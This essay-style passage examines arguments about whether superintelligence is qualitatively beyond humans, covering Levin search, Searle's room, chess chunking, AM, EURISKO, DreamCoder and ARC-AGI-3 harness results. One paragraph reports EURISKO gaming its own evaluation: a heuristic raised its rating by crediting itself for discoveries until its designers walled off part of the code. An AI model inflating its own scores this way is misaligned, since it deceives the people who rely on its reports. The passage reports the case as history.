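The other source of the gap is the choice of program. A person with a fast computer still needs to know what to run on it. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a result about problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring. For any such problem, there is a single method that requires no insight into the problem and is as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor.

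The method is to run every possible program at once. As *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes it, a program that is l bits long (a bit is a single 0 or 1) gets a share of the running time proportional to 2⁻ˡ, so each additional bit halves the share. One version of the search works in phases:

1. In phase i, take every program shorter than i bits, and run each one for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps. In phase 4, for example, one-bit programs get eight steps, two-bit programs get four and three-bit programs get two.
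2. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it. If the answer is right, stop.
3. If no program has succeeded, go on to the next phase, which allows each program twice as many steps.

Suppose the fastest program for a problem is 20 bits long. The search spends about a millionth of its time running that program, so it takes about a million times as long as the program would alone. This factor depends on the program's length and doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If the program's running time grows as n², so does the search's.

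If P equals NP, people already have a method, Levin's search, that finds solutions to NP-complete problems in polynomial time whenever solutions exist. It would work even if nobody ever learned which of the programs it runs was responsible.

Nobody uses the search, because the factor is too large for programs of useful length. Twenty bits is less than three characters of text. At 50 bits, or about six characters, the factor is 10¹⁵, the same as the clerk's slowdown relative to a brain. At 1,000 bits, or about two lines of text, it is 10³⁰¹, and useful programs are typically far longer than that. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* says the factor "somewhat limits the applicability" of the search.

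The computer scientist Marcus Hutter found a way to shrink the factor. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), his algorithm is at most five times slower than the best program whose correctness and running time can be formally proved. It searches through all possible proofs for such a guarantee while running the best program it has found so far. *The New AI* explains that Hutter's method can bring the factor as close to 1 as anyone likes, but the search adds a fixed delay that may again be huge. The delay hardly matters on a large enough problem, but such a problem could be too large for anyone ever to write down.

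*The New AI* writes Levin's factor as 1/P(p), where P(p) is the share of time the search gives to program p. In the simplest version, that share depends only on the program's length. A good mathematician divides her time very differently and might spend one hour in a hundred on the right approach. Raising the share from 10⁻³⁰¹ to one in a hundred changes only the constant, so the mathematician and the blind search are equally good by the standard of Levin's theorem. If a superintelligence is better than us mainly because it tries the right ideas first, the theorem doesn't measure that advantage.

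Sullivan's remark that people could also invent whatever the larger brain invents, given even longer, is true in about the same sense that Levin's search is optimal. Aaronson compares evolution with a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard, the image creationists use to argue that evolution is hopeless. Both processes work by trial and error, and the tornado could succeed in principle, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. In simulations, evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, and this difference in growth determines whether trial and error produces animals.

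### Hard problems for people and for stronger minds

Yudkowsky compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the gap between NP and P. Aaronson's essay gives this comparison some support with an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, even though the answer is the same fact. Aaronson concludes that much of what we call knowledge is having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time.

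By this standard, being able to compute something in principle often doesn't count as knowing it. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Anyone could have tried to beat the record by naming "the first prime larger than that one". The phrase describes exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually print it. Mathematicians still wouldn't say they know that prime, and Aaronson suggests this is because nobody has an efficient method that provably produces it. Claiming that people can already think whatever a superintelligence can think looks a lot like claiming to know that prime.

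The comparison between NP and invention fails for individual ideas, though, because P and NP describe how effort grows across an infinite family of problems, and one idea has no rate of growth. Once somebody has found a particular proof, a trivial program can print it. So no result about P and NP could prove that a specific discovery is beyond human beings.

The comparison also assumes that checking is easy. Aaronson raises the possibility that there is no efficient procedure for recognising great art or poetry, in which case composing it wouldn't be in NP. Some scientific theories may also be hard to check, since testing them can take decades. Sullivan's method of trying everything fails for such ideas too.

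A superintelligence would also face hard problems. Aaronson stresses that when complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they mean that it seems at least as hard for people as for computers. People have no special knack for factoring, for example. Greater speed would not overcome exponential growth either. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, a mind 10²⁰ times faster than ours could only handle an n about 66 larger in the same time.

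An AI could be far from perfect and still be much better than people at important tasks. Nobody knows whether White can force a win in chess, and probably no machine will ever be able to search the whole game, but chess engines still beat every human player. A small advantage in each decision can add up, and most practical problems don't require the best possible answer.

Intractability also applies to whole classes of problems, many of which contain cases that are easy for anyone who sees the pattern. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle, which implies that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. A person sees this immediately. Given the problem as a long logical formula, a standard solving program of the kind Aaronson describes tries one arrangement after another, and each fails. Researchers have proved that large classes of such programs need an exponential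 number of steps. The person is far slower than the program but does better because she has the concept of counting.

The 1996 discussion contains an accidental example. James Rogers, a member of the list, wrote that he could calculate 5203¹²⁷, "albeit pretty slowly". Clark (1996), in *Singularity Worship*, asked whether Rogers could also find its prime factors, and answered that the universe would end first. The number has 472 digits, and for most numbers of that size Clark would have been right. But 5203 is 11² × 43, so the full factorization is 11²⁵⁴ × 43¹²⁷.

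A mind with better concepts than ours might find many such shortcuts in problems we consider hopeless. It would then be much more able than we are for reasons other than speed, and no theorem about hard problems rules this out. This supports Yudkowsky's view, but so far it shows only a difference in what minds can find, since anyone who has seen the trick with 5,203 can use it on the next number.

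### Aaronson on the limits of universality

Aaronson has argued both that enormous differences in computational resources matter and that people are already universal. In his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, he says he has real trouble with the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. His reason, which resembles Sullivan's analogy with GlooP, is that machines above a certain threshold can all simulate each other, so there is no higher level to reach. He thought a person whose mind ran ten thousand times faster than ours would be very impressive, but that we could still understand their history "by playing it in extreme slow motion". At our speed, one year of their history would take ten thousand years to play.

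He later put the idea more precisely, conjecturing that for every AI that can exist in the physical world, there is some number k such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran k times slower. He added that k could be something like 10²⁰.

With k at 10²⁰, one second of the AI's thinking would last about three trillion years, more than 200 times the present age of the universe. By the standard in Aaronson's own 2011 essay, a difference that large is qualitative. This is consistent with his conjecture, which is about what people could understand with unlimited time, while the essay is about what anyone can do in the time available. But then Sullivan can be right about the conjecture and Yudkowsky about the practical conclusion, much as in 1996.

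The conjecture may also be wrong. One reply was that a well-trained, fast, immortal dog could simulate Mathematica, a program that does university mathematics, so by Aaronson's reasoning the dog should be capable of understanding calculus. Real dogs can't follow written rules, but some universal machines have only a couple of dozen rules, and an animal could conceivably be trained to press one of several levers depending on which symbol it sees. If this worked, the dog would be part of a universal machine and would understand no more calculus than before. So a ceiling on what machines can compute can't explain why people understand things. People must have something the dog lacks, and Aaronson would need to show that this, too, has reached a ceiling.

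### Following every step without understanding the whole

Clark and Rogers disagreed about whether understanding the parts of a computation amounts to understanding the whole computation. Rogers said he could show what happens in each transistor of a processor during every operation. Clark replied that Rogers could do this for any one operation, but not for all of them. Rogers said that anyone could do the same computation by moving pebbles. Clark agreed, but said that nobody would then understand the pebbles.

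Clark was right that nobody can examine billions of operations individually, but we don't always have to. A program that sorts a million names may make about twenty million comparisons, and a student who has read its ten lines and a proof that they work knows what all those comparisons achieve. The number of steps matters less than whether there is a short explanation of what they accomplish together.

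Clark then argued that there may be no such explanation, because Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. He concluded that people can't predict what a program will do and have to run it to find out. This is too strong, because Turing's proof only rules out a single method that works for all programs. Many individual programs are easy to predict, including the machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Clark could have said instead that some programs may be impossible to predict without running them, and that nobody can promise a superintelligence won't be one of them.

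In a famous 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, follows the instructions, and passes back answers so good that the people believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that since the man can follow the rules without understanding Chinese, running a program can't be enough for understanding.

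The "systems reply" to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and his notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second mind, which understands Chinese but isn't his.

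Aaronson reports another answer to Searle, which is that Searle's story leads us to imagine a stupid program, something like the impossibly large table of replies described earlier. A program small enough to exist would have to contain representations of abstract concepts and an ability to reason, and then it's no longer obvious that nothing in the room understands. Aaronson finds this answer extremely interesting because it would mean that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth affects whether something has a mind, but he is reluctant to take a side.

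None of these answers helps Sullivan much. Searle and his critics disagree about whether the room understands Chinese, but they agree that the man in it learns none. If the systems reply is right, people who simulated a superintelligence would bring about an understanding of its ideas without sharing it, just as the man with two minds in his head would not share the second mind's understanding of Chinese.

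Searle's instructions now more or less exist. Anyone can download Mistral Large 4, which according to news.at should handle more than 160 languages, presumably including Chinese. Working out a 20-token reply by hand would take the clerk some 66,000 years and teach her almost nothing. If she instead ran the model on a suitable computer and asked it for lessons, she would probably know some Chinese by the evening. So a mind that is willing and able to teach helps her far more than the ability to simulate it, and Turing's work doesn't guarantee that she will get such a teacher or be able to follow the lessons.

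### Attempts to settle the matter with a proof

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued from computability that superintelligence cannot be achieved. He modelled minds as systems that interact with the world and change in ways that no fixed program determines, and found that such systems can do more than a Turing machine. These systems form an infinite hierarchy, and he placed the upper bound of human intelligence at a level called Σ₂. This level contains problems that no Turing machine can solve, such as whether a given program, allowed to run forever, will ever stop printing symbols. The difficulty of some problems at this level grows faster than any computable function, so he concluded that even exponential growth in computing power wouldn't take a system past that level.

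An upper bound of Σ₂ doesn't show that people can solve such problems, and there is no good evidence that they can. The extra power also depends on minds that keep changing forever. Over any finite lifetime, a big enough table could list everything a person would do, so an ordinary machine could match it in principle. A larger problem is that if being smarter than a human means solving problems above Σ₂, the definition excludes a machine that cured every disease and did a century of physics in an afternoon, which Yudkowsky and Sullivan would both have called superintelligent.

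The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues tried a similar argument from computational complexity in 2024. They imagined an engineer who can use any machine-learning method on data about human behaviour. She has to produce a program of limited size whose responses match people's at least somewhat more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that a fast method guaranteed to do this would also give a fast method for problems at least as hard as any in NP, which hardly anyone believes is possible. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future will be decoys at best, however human they seem.

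Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It covers more or less any pattern of situations and responses, including those chosen to be as hard as possible to learn, while human behaviour is one particular pattern with a lot of regularity. He added that a repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like" and would have to account for each learning system being better at learning some patterns than others. I think the reply succeeds, mostly because nothing in the proof seems to depend on facts about people. If the proof worked, it would rule out learning to imitate almost anything complicated. Even a sound version would address how hard a program is to find, not how capable it could be once somebody had it.

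In *Beyond Turing Equivalence*, Sloman (1996) argued that proofs like these tend not to help explain minds. The only well-defined notion of computation, he wrote, is whatever a Turing machine or its equivalent can generate, and this is too general. Many computations involve nothing mental, and some are abstract structures rather than processes. He proposed classifying architectures instead, by what parts a system has, which of them can change independently, and how they affect one another. Some parts would play the role of beliefs and others the role of desires. He left open whether every useful part would be computational.

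Sloman proposes a research programme and doesn't say which architectures are better, but his proposal identifies what Turing-equivalence leaves out of Yudkowsky's example of Kasparov joined to Deep Blue. The loosely and the closely integrated Kasparov might choose the same moves, and we can't use a theory of what is computable to distinguish them. But only the closely integrated Kasparov perceives what the computer has found and can go on to think with it.

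## Whether computing power can build new concepts by itself

Kasparov could perceive much of a chess position without a computer's help. Psychologists have measured how much strong players take in at a glance, and the results bear on the second step of Yudkowsky's argument, that enough computing power could turn any structure into a primitive.

### What chess players see

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested three players, from a novice to a master. In one task, players rebuilt a position from memory after seeing it for five seconds; in the other, they copied a position that stayed in view. Chase and Simon used the glances back at the board and the long pauses between placements to work out which pieces a player handled as a single unit, or "chunk". A castled king with its rook and three pawns, for example, may be one chunk for an experienced player but five separate pieces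 for a beginner.

In this kind of test, a master puts back nearly all of the two dozen or so pieces, a good amateur about half and a novice about eight. But when experimenters scattered the same pieces at random, everyone recalled only three or four, so masters don't simply have better memories. They remember a few units, as everybody does, but each of their units contains several pieces.

Later experiments found that strong players do have a small advantage on random boards. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* attributes it to the bits of order that random positions contain by chance. The article also describes a theory that experts store "templates", familiar arrangements with slots for the pieces that vary from game to game.

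People can therefore turn structures into primitives, but a chess master has done so with only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A master is usually estimated to know about 50,000 chunks, while there are about 13 billion ways to place just four pieces on the board, ignoring the rules of chess. Masters learn the patterns that recur in real games, and some of that learning doesn't transfer even to mirror images of positions, which they find harder to recall. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a larger brain would learn the other billions of patterns, or would play better if it did.

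### How one new concept shortens a search

Suppose a machine has ten primitive operations and has to find a particular 12-step program. There are 10¹² candidates. If the right program is the same four-step pattern repeated three times, and the machine names that pattern and uses it as an eleventh primitive, the program has only three steps and there are only 11³, or 1,331, candidates.

The gain depends on having named the right pattern. If the machine also names 990 useless ones, it has 1,001 primitives and about a billion three-step programs to try. For a machine that tests a million candidates a second:

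| Primitives | Steps | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 10 | 12 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| The 10 and the right pattern | 3 | 1,331 | about a thousandth of a second |
| The same 11 and 990 useless patterns | 3 | 10⁹ | 17 minutes |
| The 10 and every four-step pattern | 3 | 10¹² | 12 days |

The last row shows the result of taking Yudkowsky's second step literally. There are 10,000 possible four-step patterns, and a machine that turns all of them into primitives has just as many candidates to search as when it started. Every four-step pattern would be obvious in retrospect, but the machine would be no better at finding the program without a way to choose which primitives to try first.

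Even a good concept can slow some searches. If the machine later needs a 12-step program that doesn't use the named pattern, the extra primitive roughly triples the number of candidates, from 10¹² to 11¹².

The machine can find the right pattern with much less computation by solving an easier problem first. If some smaller task needs only the four-step pattern, the machine can find it among 10,000 candidates, name it, and then find the full program among 1,331. It then searches about 11,000 candidates in total instead of a trillion. But the machine has to meet the easy problem before the hard one, and keep this pattern while forgetting most of the others it comes across.

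### AM and why it stalled

In 1975, Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM that built concepts in much this way. AM began with 115 concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing what to do next. It kept a list of possible tasks, rated each by the reasons for doing it, and worked on the most promising.

AM routinely took an operation with two inputs and gave it the same input twice, which turned addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. It also ran operations backwards. Running multiplication backwards led AM to the divisors of a number, and from there to the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes. It then found that every number it tried could be broken into primes in only one way.

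*Results* (1976), a draft chapter of Lenat's thesis, estimates that AM added 25 "winning" concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 losers in about an hour of computing. This is less impressive than Lenat's summary in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, which says AM rediscovered "hundreds of common concepts" in an hour. AM also needed its user to supply efficient ways to find square roots and divisors. The user also named the primes result "the unique factorization theorem", so some of what looks like AM's insight came from a person who already knew which results mattered.

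Lenat also tested how much AM depended on choosing its tasks well. When AM picked at random from the best 20 tasks on its list, it needed about three times as much computing to reach each major discovery. When it kept every proposed task and picked at random from all of them, useless concepts multiplied and AM slowed down by a factor of at least a hundred.

Lenat concluded that an unlimited number of processors, working on every task at once, would make big discoveries at an accelerating pace. So Yudkowsky's claim is true of AM in one sense. But the list of tasks would grow exponentially, and the number of processors would have to grow with it. He thought having a single processor imitate them would be a losing idea, because the intelligent part of AM's behaviour was its sensible choice of what to do next.

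AM's performance declined towards the end of its runs. Seven years later, Lenat explained why in *EURISKO*. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and made new concepts by changing or combining these pieces. To generalise "set of sets", for instance, it could replace "Set" with "List". Small changes like this often produced something meaningful because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so useful mathematical ideas tend to be short in Lisp. But as AM built concepts on top of concepts, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a random change to code that long rarely produces anything useful.

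Faster computers would have helped only a little. With ten primitives, as in the search example, a machine a million times faster could search definitions that were six steps longer in the same time.

### EURISKO's new vocabulary

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown traced AM's failure to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it opened up. They saw an obvious remedy in having the program explore heuristics as one more subject, but this was much harder than Lenat expected. A heuristic in AM had an "if" part and a "then" part, each sometimes over a page of code, and almost any change made the heuristic useless.

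EURISKO, the successor to AM, worked better because it described heuristics in a different vocabulary. Lenat and his colleagues looked for bits of code that many heuristics shared and gave each its own labelled slot, such as one for things to print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics again. EURISKO itself eventually helped find these slots, defining on average one new kind for every seven heuristics it discovered.

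The program's best-known success was in a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO's fleet won the American national tournament in 1981, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament, but Lenat's team had entered 146 concepts about it by hand, and the search took more than a thousand hours of computing.

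EURISKO also showed what can go wrong when a program rates its own concepts. One heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat's team couldn't see why until they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. They had to put part of the code where EURISKO couldn't change it. More computing power would not have fixed this fault, and with it the program might have found other ways to inflate its ratings sooner.

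*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) noted that, despite the excitement over AM, no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. Yudkowsky had a similar worry in 1998. He thought a self-improving AI might get past a bottleneck by running more slowly and searching wider and deeper, but that this might not be enough if the cause lay deep in its architecture. EURISKO's trouble with heuristics was of that kind, and a better representation fixed it.

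### When learned shortcuts slow a system down

AM and EURISKO had difficulty inventing good concepts. Other programs of the 1980s learned correct shortcuts that slowed them down.

Steven Minton studied this in PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules from its own solutions. Each rule told PRODIGY which options to try or avoid, but the program had to check whether a rule applied before using it. These checks could take more time than the rules saved, which Minton called the "utility problem". A rule is worth keeping only if the time it saves when it applies, multiplied by how often it applies, is greater than the time spent checking it. For example, a rule that saves 100 milliseconds but applies to only one decision in 50 saves an average of two milliseconds per decision. If checking it takes five milliseconds, PRODIGY runs faster without it. Minton had the program estimate these quantities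 and discard rules that took more time than they saved.

Soar, a general problem-solving program, had a worse version of the difficulty. Whenever it solved part of a problem, it automatically stored a new rule, which its designers called a chunk, after the psychologists' term. Some chunks took a great deal of computation to check. If a chunk has ten conditions and each can match three things in memory, there may be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combinations to consider. Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed in 1990 that a few of these "expensive chunks" could slow the whole system down. They fixed this by restricting how Soar could represent information, which kept matching fast but limited what a single chunk could express.

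Yudkowsky warned about this matching time in his 2002 paper. A mind with much more computing power could keep more rules, including some that rarely apply. But the time needed to match an expensive chunk grows exponentially with its number of conditions, so extra power wouldn't let the mind keep every rule.

### DreamCoder

Kevin Ellis and colleagues built DreamCoder, a program that does library learning, which means that it names patterns that recur in its solutions and reuses them as building blocks. People give it a set of tasks, usually as examples of inputs and the correct outputs. It then repeats three phases:

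1. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying the likeliest candidates first.
2. In one kind of "sleep", it looks through its solutions for patterns to add to its library.
3. In the other kind, it trains a neural network to look at a task and predict which parts of the library the solution will need. As *DreamCoder* (2020) explains, it practises on "fantasy" programs that it generates from the library itself.

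The sleep phases address the two problems in the search example. The first phase selects the patterns worth naming. The second makes a large set of named patterns easier to search, because the network narrows down which ones to try. If the network correctly picked out 20 plausible primitives from the machine's 1,001, there would be only 8,000 three-step programs to try instead of about a billion.

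DreamCoder chooses patterns by compression, favoring the library that gives the shortest combined length for the library and all the solutions. Defining a four-step pattern takes four symbols, and each use replaces four symbols with one, saving three. If the pattern occurs once, naming it makes the total one symbol longer. If it occurs three times, the total is five symbols shorter. The real calculation uses probabilities, so common symbols count for less than rare ones. DreamCoder also rewrites its programs in equivalent forms to find patterns that aren't visible at first. For example, "5 + 5" and "8 + 8" look different, but both can be written as "double" applied to a number.

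*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) had described much the same principle. In its model, a learner makes new definitions to shorten its most useful conjectures. DreamCoder turned that principle into a quantity a program can calculate, so its designers didn't have to write hundreds of rules about which concepts are interesting.

In one experiment with lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned a function that finds the largest number in a list, used it to build one that finds the nth largest, and used that to sort the list. Written in the original primitives, the sorting program would have been 32 function calls long, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. With its learned library, DreamCoder found it in minutes. It also worked in seven other areas, including physics, drawing and building towers from blocks. In physics,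 it started from arithmetic and general operations on lists, built up operations on vectors, and learned most of a set of 60 textbook formulas.

No realistic increase in computing power makes up for a factor like that, but DreamCoder still needed human help. People chose its tasks, including easy ones that led to harder ones, and the sorting result depended on tasks that made "largest" worth naming. So the experiment supports the idea that a machine can turn structures into primitives without a person designing each one, if it has enough related problems to learn from.

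### Libraries in language models and theorem provers

Language models start with a huge vocabulary of concepts from human text, which ought to make it easier to build a library. LEGO-Prover, a 2023 system, has a language model prove theorems by first proving smaller results, called lemmas, which it stores for later use. It collected more than 20,000 lemmas and seemed to prove more theorems as a result.

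In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si found no evidence that LEGO-Prover's proofs directly reused the stored lemmas, and some evidence that the lemmas didn't help as examples to adapt either. Once they accounted for the computation used, LEGO-Prover did no better than the same model simply asked to prove the theorem. This is Minton's utility problem again, except that the language model hardly used its shortcuts.

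Lemmas seem more useful when a prover creates them for the problem at hand. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, also from 2025, saves the lemmas it proves while working on a problem and can use them in later attempts. Together with a separate geometry program, it proved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But a lemma is a new statement in existing terms, so a prover can accumulate thousands of them without forming a new concept comparable to "prime number".

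### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

A language model that knows most of what people have written may seem to form a concept when it is only remembering one. ARC-AGI-3 makes that less likely. It is a set of small turn-based games from ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game.

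When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to its revised paper on the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on games that ARC Prize keeps private. The model played through ARC Prize's Standard harness, software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. Between moves, the model keeps only whatever notes it writes.

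A second harness, the Provider Adapter, lets the model keep its earlier reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read and condenses long conversations instead of dropping them. Astra scored almost 100% with this harness. The "effort" setting in the table controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Effort | Standard harness (cost) | Provider Adapter (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
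| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because the two figures come from different harnesses.

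In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for Sol. With its reasoning retained and long conversations condensed, Sol solved all six levels of a game, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

Keeping what it had worked out helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move, and it cost less. But with reasoning switched off there was presumably little reasoning to keep, so much of the improvement may come from remembering what happened earlier in the game rather than from keeping new concepts.

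Astra's visible notes are better evidence of concept formation. ARC Prize describes how Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which control did what, and which changes to make in which order. In one short line, it wrote a plan to extend one mechanism to length three, retract another to two, and then shorten the first to one. In a separate test where Astra could also write and run code, it built small libraries of tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what it saw.

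Astra learned the rules without trying everything. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed for each level. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from AI, but has since observed that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

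ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and that a near-perfect score doesn't prove a system is AGI. Its human players also had no tool for running code, so it isn't fair to compare them with Astra when it had one.

Strands Agents' later report, *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, claims that the company's harness raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 99.95%, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This result is harder to assess because the company was testing its own product, outside ARC Prize's controlled test. If the result is right, the harness can matter more than the difference between two leading models.

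### New kinds of concept, or more of the same kind

Nearly everything these systems have built is more of the same kind. Every entry in DreamCoder's library abbreviates a program written in the primitives DreamCoder started with. AM's primes were new to AM, but people had known of them for over two thousand years. Astra's shorthand is unfamiliar, but ARC Prize's staff could read it. None of these refutes Sullivan, because that would take a concept that people can't learn.

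Abbreviations can still change what a mind can find, as the sorting program shows. Yudkowsky's middle outcome, in which a mind builds the old kinds of structure out of larger primitives, requires only such abbreviations. His best outcome, a qualitatively new layer of structures, would be closer to what happened when EURISKO's heuristics acquired a new vocabulary. In Lenat's model, such changes of representation are possible but are the rarest step, and in EURISKO people made many of them. Even after these changes, the new slots held the same sort of code as before, in smaller pieces.

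These examples, like the concepts researchers have found inside language models, are biased towards what people can read. People can read DreamCoder's library and Astra's notes, but the network that guides DreamCoder's search stores what it has learned as numbers, and the reasoning Astra keeps between moves in the Provider Adapter is not readable.

Concepts also have to fit evidence about the world, which computing power alone can't supply. Lenat warned that a program experimenting inside a simulation of Newton's physics could rediscover Newton's laws, or restate them more elegantly, but would never arrive at Einstein's, because the simulation contains no relativistic effects. A mind that started with all human knowledge would have far more to work with, including the measurements that Newton's laws fail to explain. For anything that knowledge doesn't cover, it would have to do new experiments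 and, as Max More pointed out, wait for them to finish.

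## Whether one system can hold and combine all human knowledge

Yudkowsky's phrase about perceiving all human knowledge "in a single flash of experience" covers three abilities: storing everything people know, having it all in view at the same moment, and combining any piece of it with any other. Storage is by far the easiest of these, but discoveries would come from combining knowledge.

### Storing knowledge and having it in view

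A hundred million scientific papers of about 10,000 tokens each come to 10¹² tokens, or about four terabytes of text, which fits on one hard drive. A language model that can't look things up has to store them in its parameters, which hold less. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and found that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact appears around a thousand times in training, and about half as much if each fact appears a hundred times. At the higher rate, a trillion parameters could store 20,000 bits per paper, or about 2,500 letters of plain text. That is enough for the main findings but not for the details, and most papers appear in training far fewer than a hundred times.

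A model's context window is the text it can take into account when producing the next token. A window of a million tokens holds about 100 of the papers, or one millionth of the total.

A model may also fail to use what is in its context window. In *NoLiMa*, Ali Modarressi and colleagues (2025) hid one sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared no important words with it. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the sentence with its own knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden. All the models were supposed to handle at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 most of them scored less than half their score on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

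Newer models are much better at finding passages in long texts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test in which the model must repeat the reply to one of eight very similar requests hidden in about a million tokens of conversation. The earlier Sonnet 4.5 had scored 18.5%. The test only requires the model to find and repeat a passage, so the scores are little evidence of how well it can combine passages.

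### Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, provided the best-known evidence that papers nobody has read together can contain discoveries. In 1986 he introduced the idea of "undiscovered public knowledge". If one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, a reader of both could infer that A might affect C. If the groups never cite each other and no other paper cites them together, perhaps nobody has read both.

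His first example involved fish oil and Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. These patients tend to have thick blood, and their platelets (the cells that form clots) tend to clump easily. An ingredient of fish oil reduces both the thickness and the clumping. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which nobody had suggested in print. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he made the connection by going through titles by hand.

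Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah then reported a trial at Albany Medical College in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil and cooled their hands in water until the blood flow in a finger stopped. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease, benefited. Of those who had an attack in the cold-water test at the start, five of the 11 taking fish oil later had none, compared with one of the nine taking olive oil.

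Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for his method, and people still often describe the case as a successful prediction. But *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled 20 trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, including three of essential fatty acids such as those in fish oil, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. Most of the trials were of poor quality, so this doesn't show that fish oil is useless. Another review, *Nutritional Strategies to Increase Nitric Oxide Signaling in Raynaud's Phenomenon*, concluded that no alternative therapy had proved effective.

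Swanson found a good hypothesis that doctors could have found earlier, but he hadn't shown that fish oil worked as a treatment. Each link in a chain of reasoning can be true and the conclusion still false. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany the disease without causing the attacks. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) accepted this in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, writing that the purpose of combining two literatures was to draw attention to an association worth investigating, not to prove it.

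Swanson and Smalheiser listed seven examples from their first ten years. The second seems to have held up better than the fish oil one. Swanson found 11 indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium, and more than 12 research groups afterwards reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or an improvement when patients took it. In another example, Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection suggesting that the painkiller indomethacin could make patients' thinking worse, although doctors had some evidence that it protects against Alzheimer's disease.

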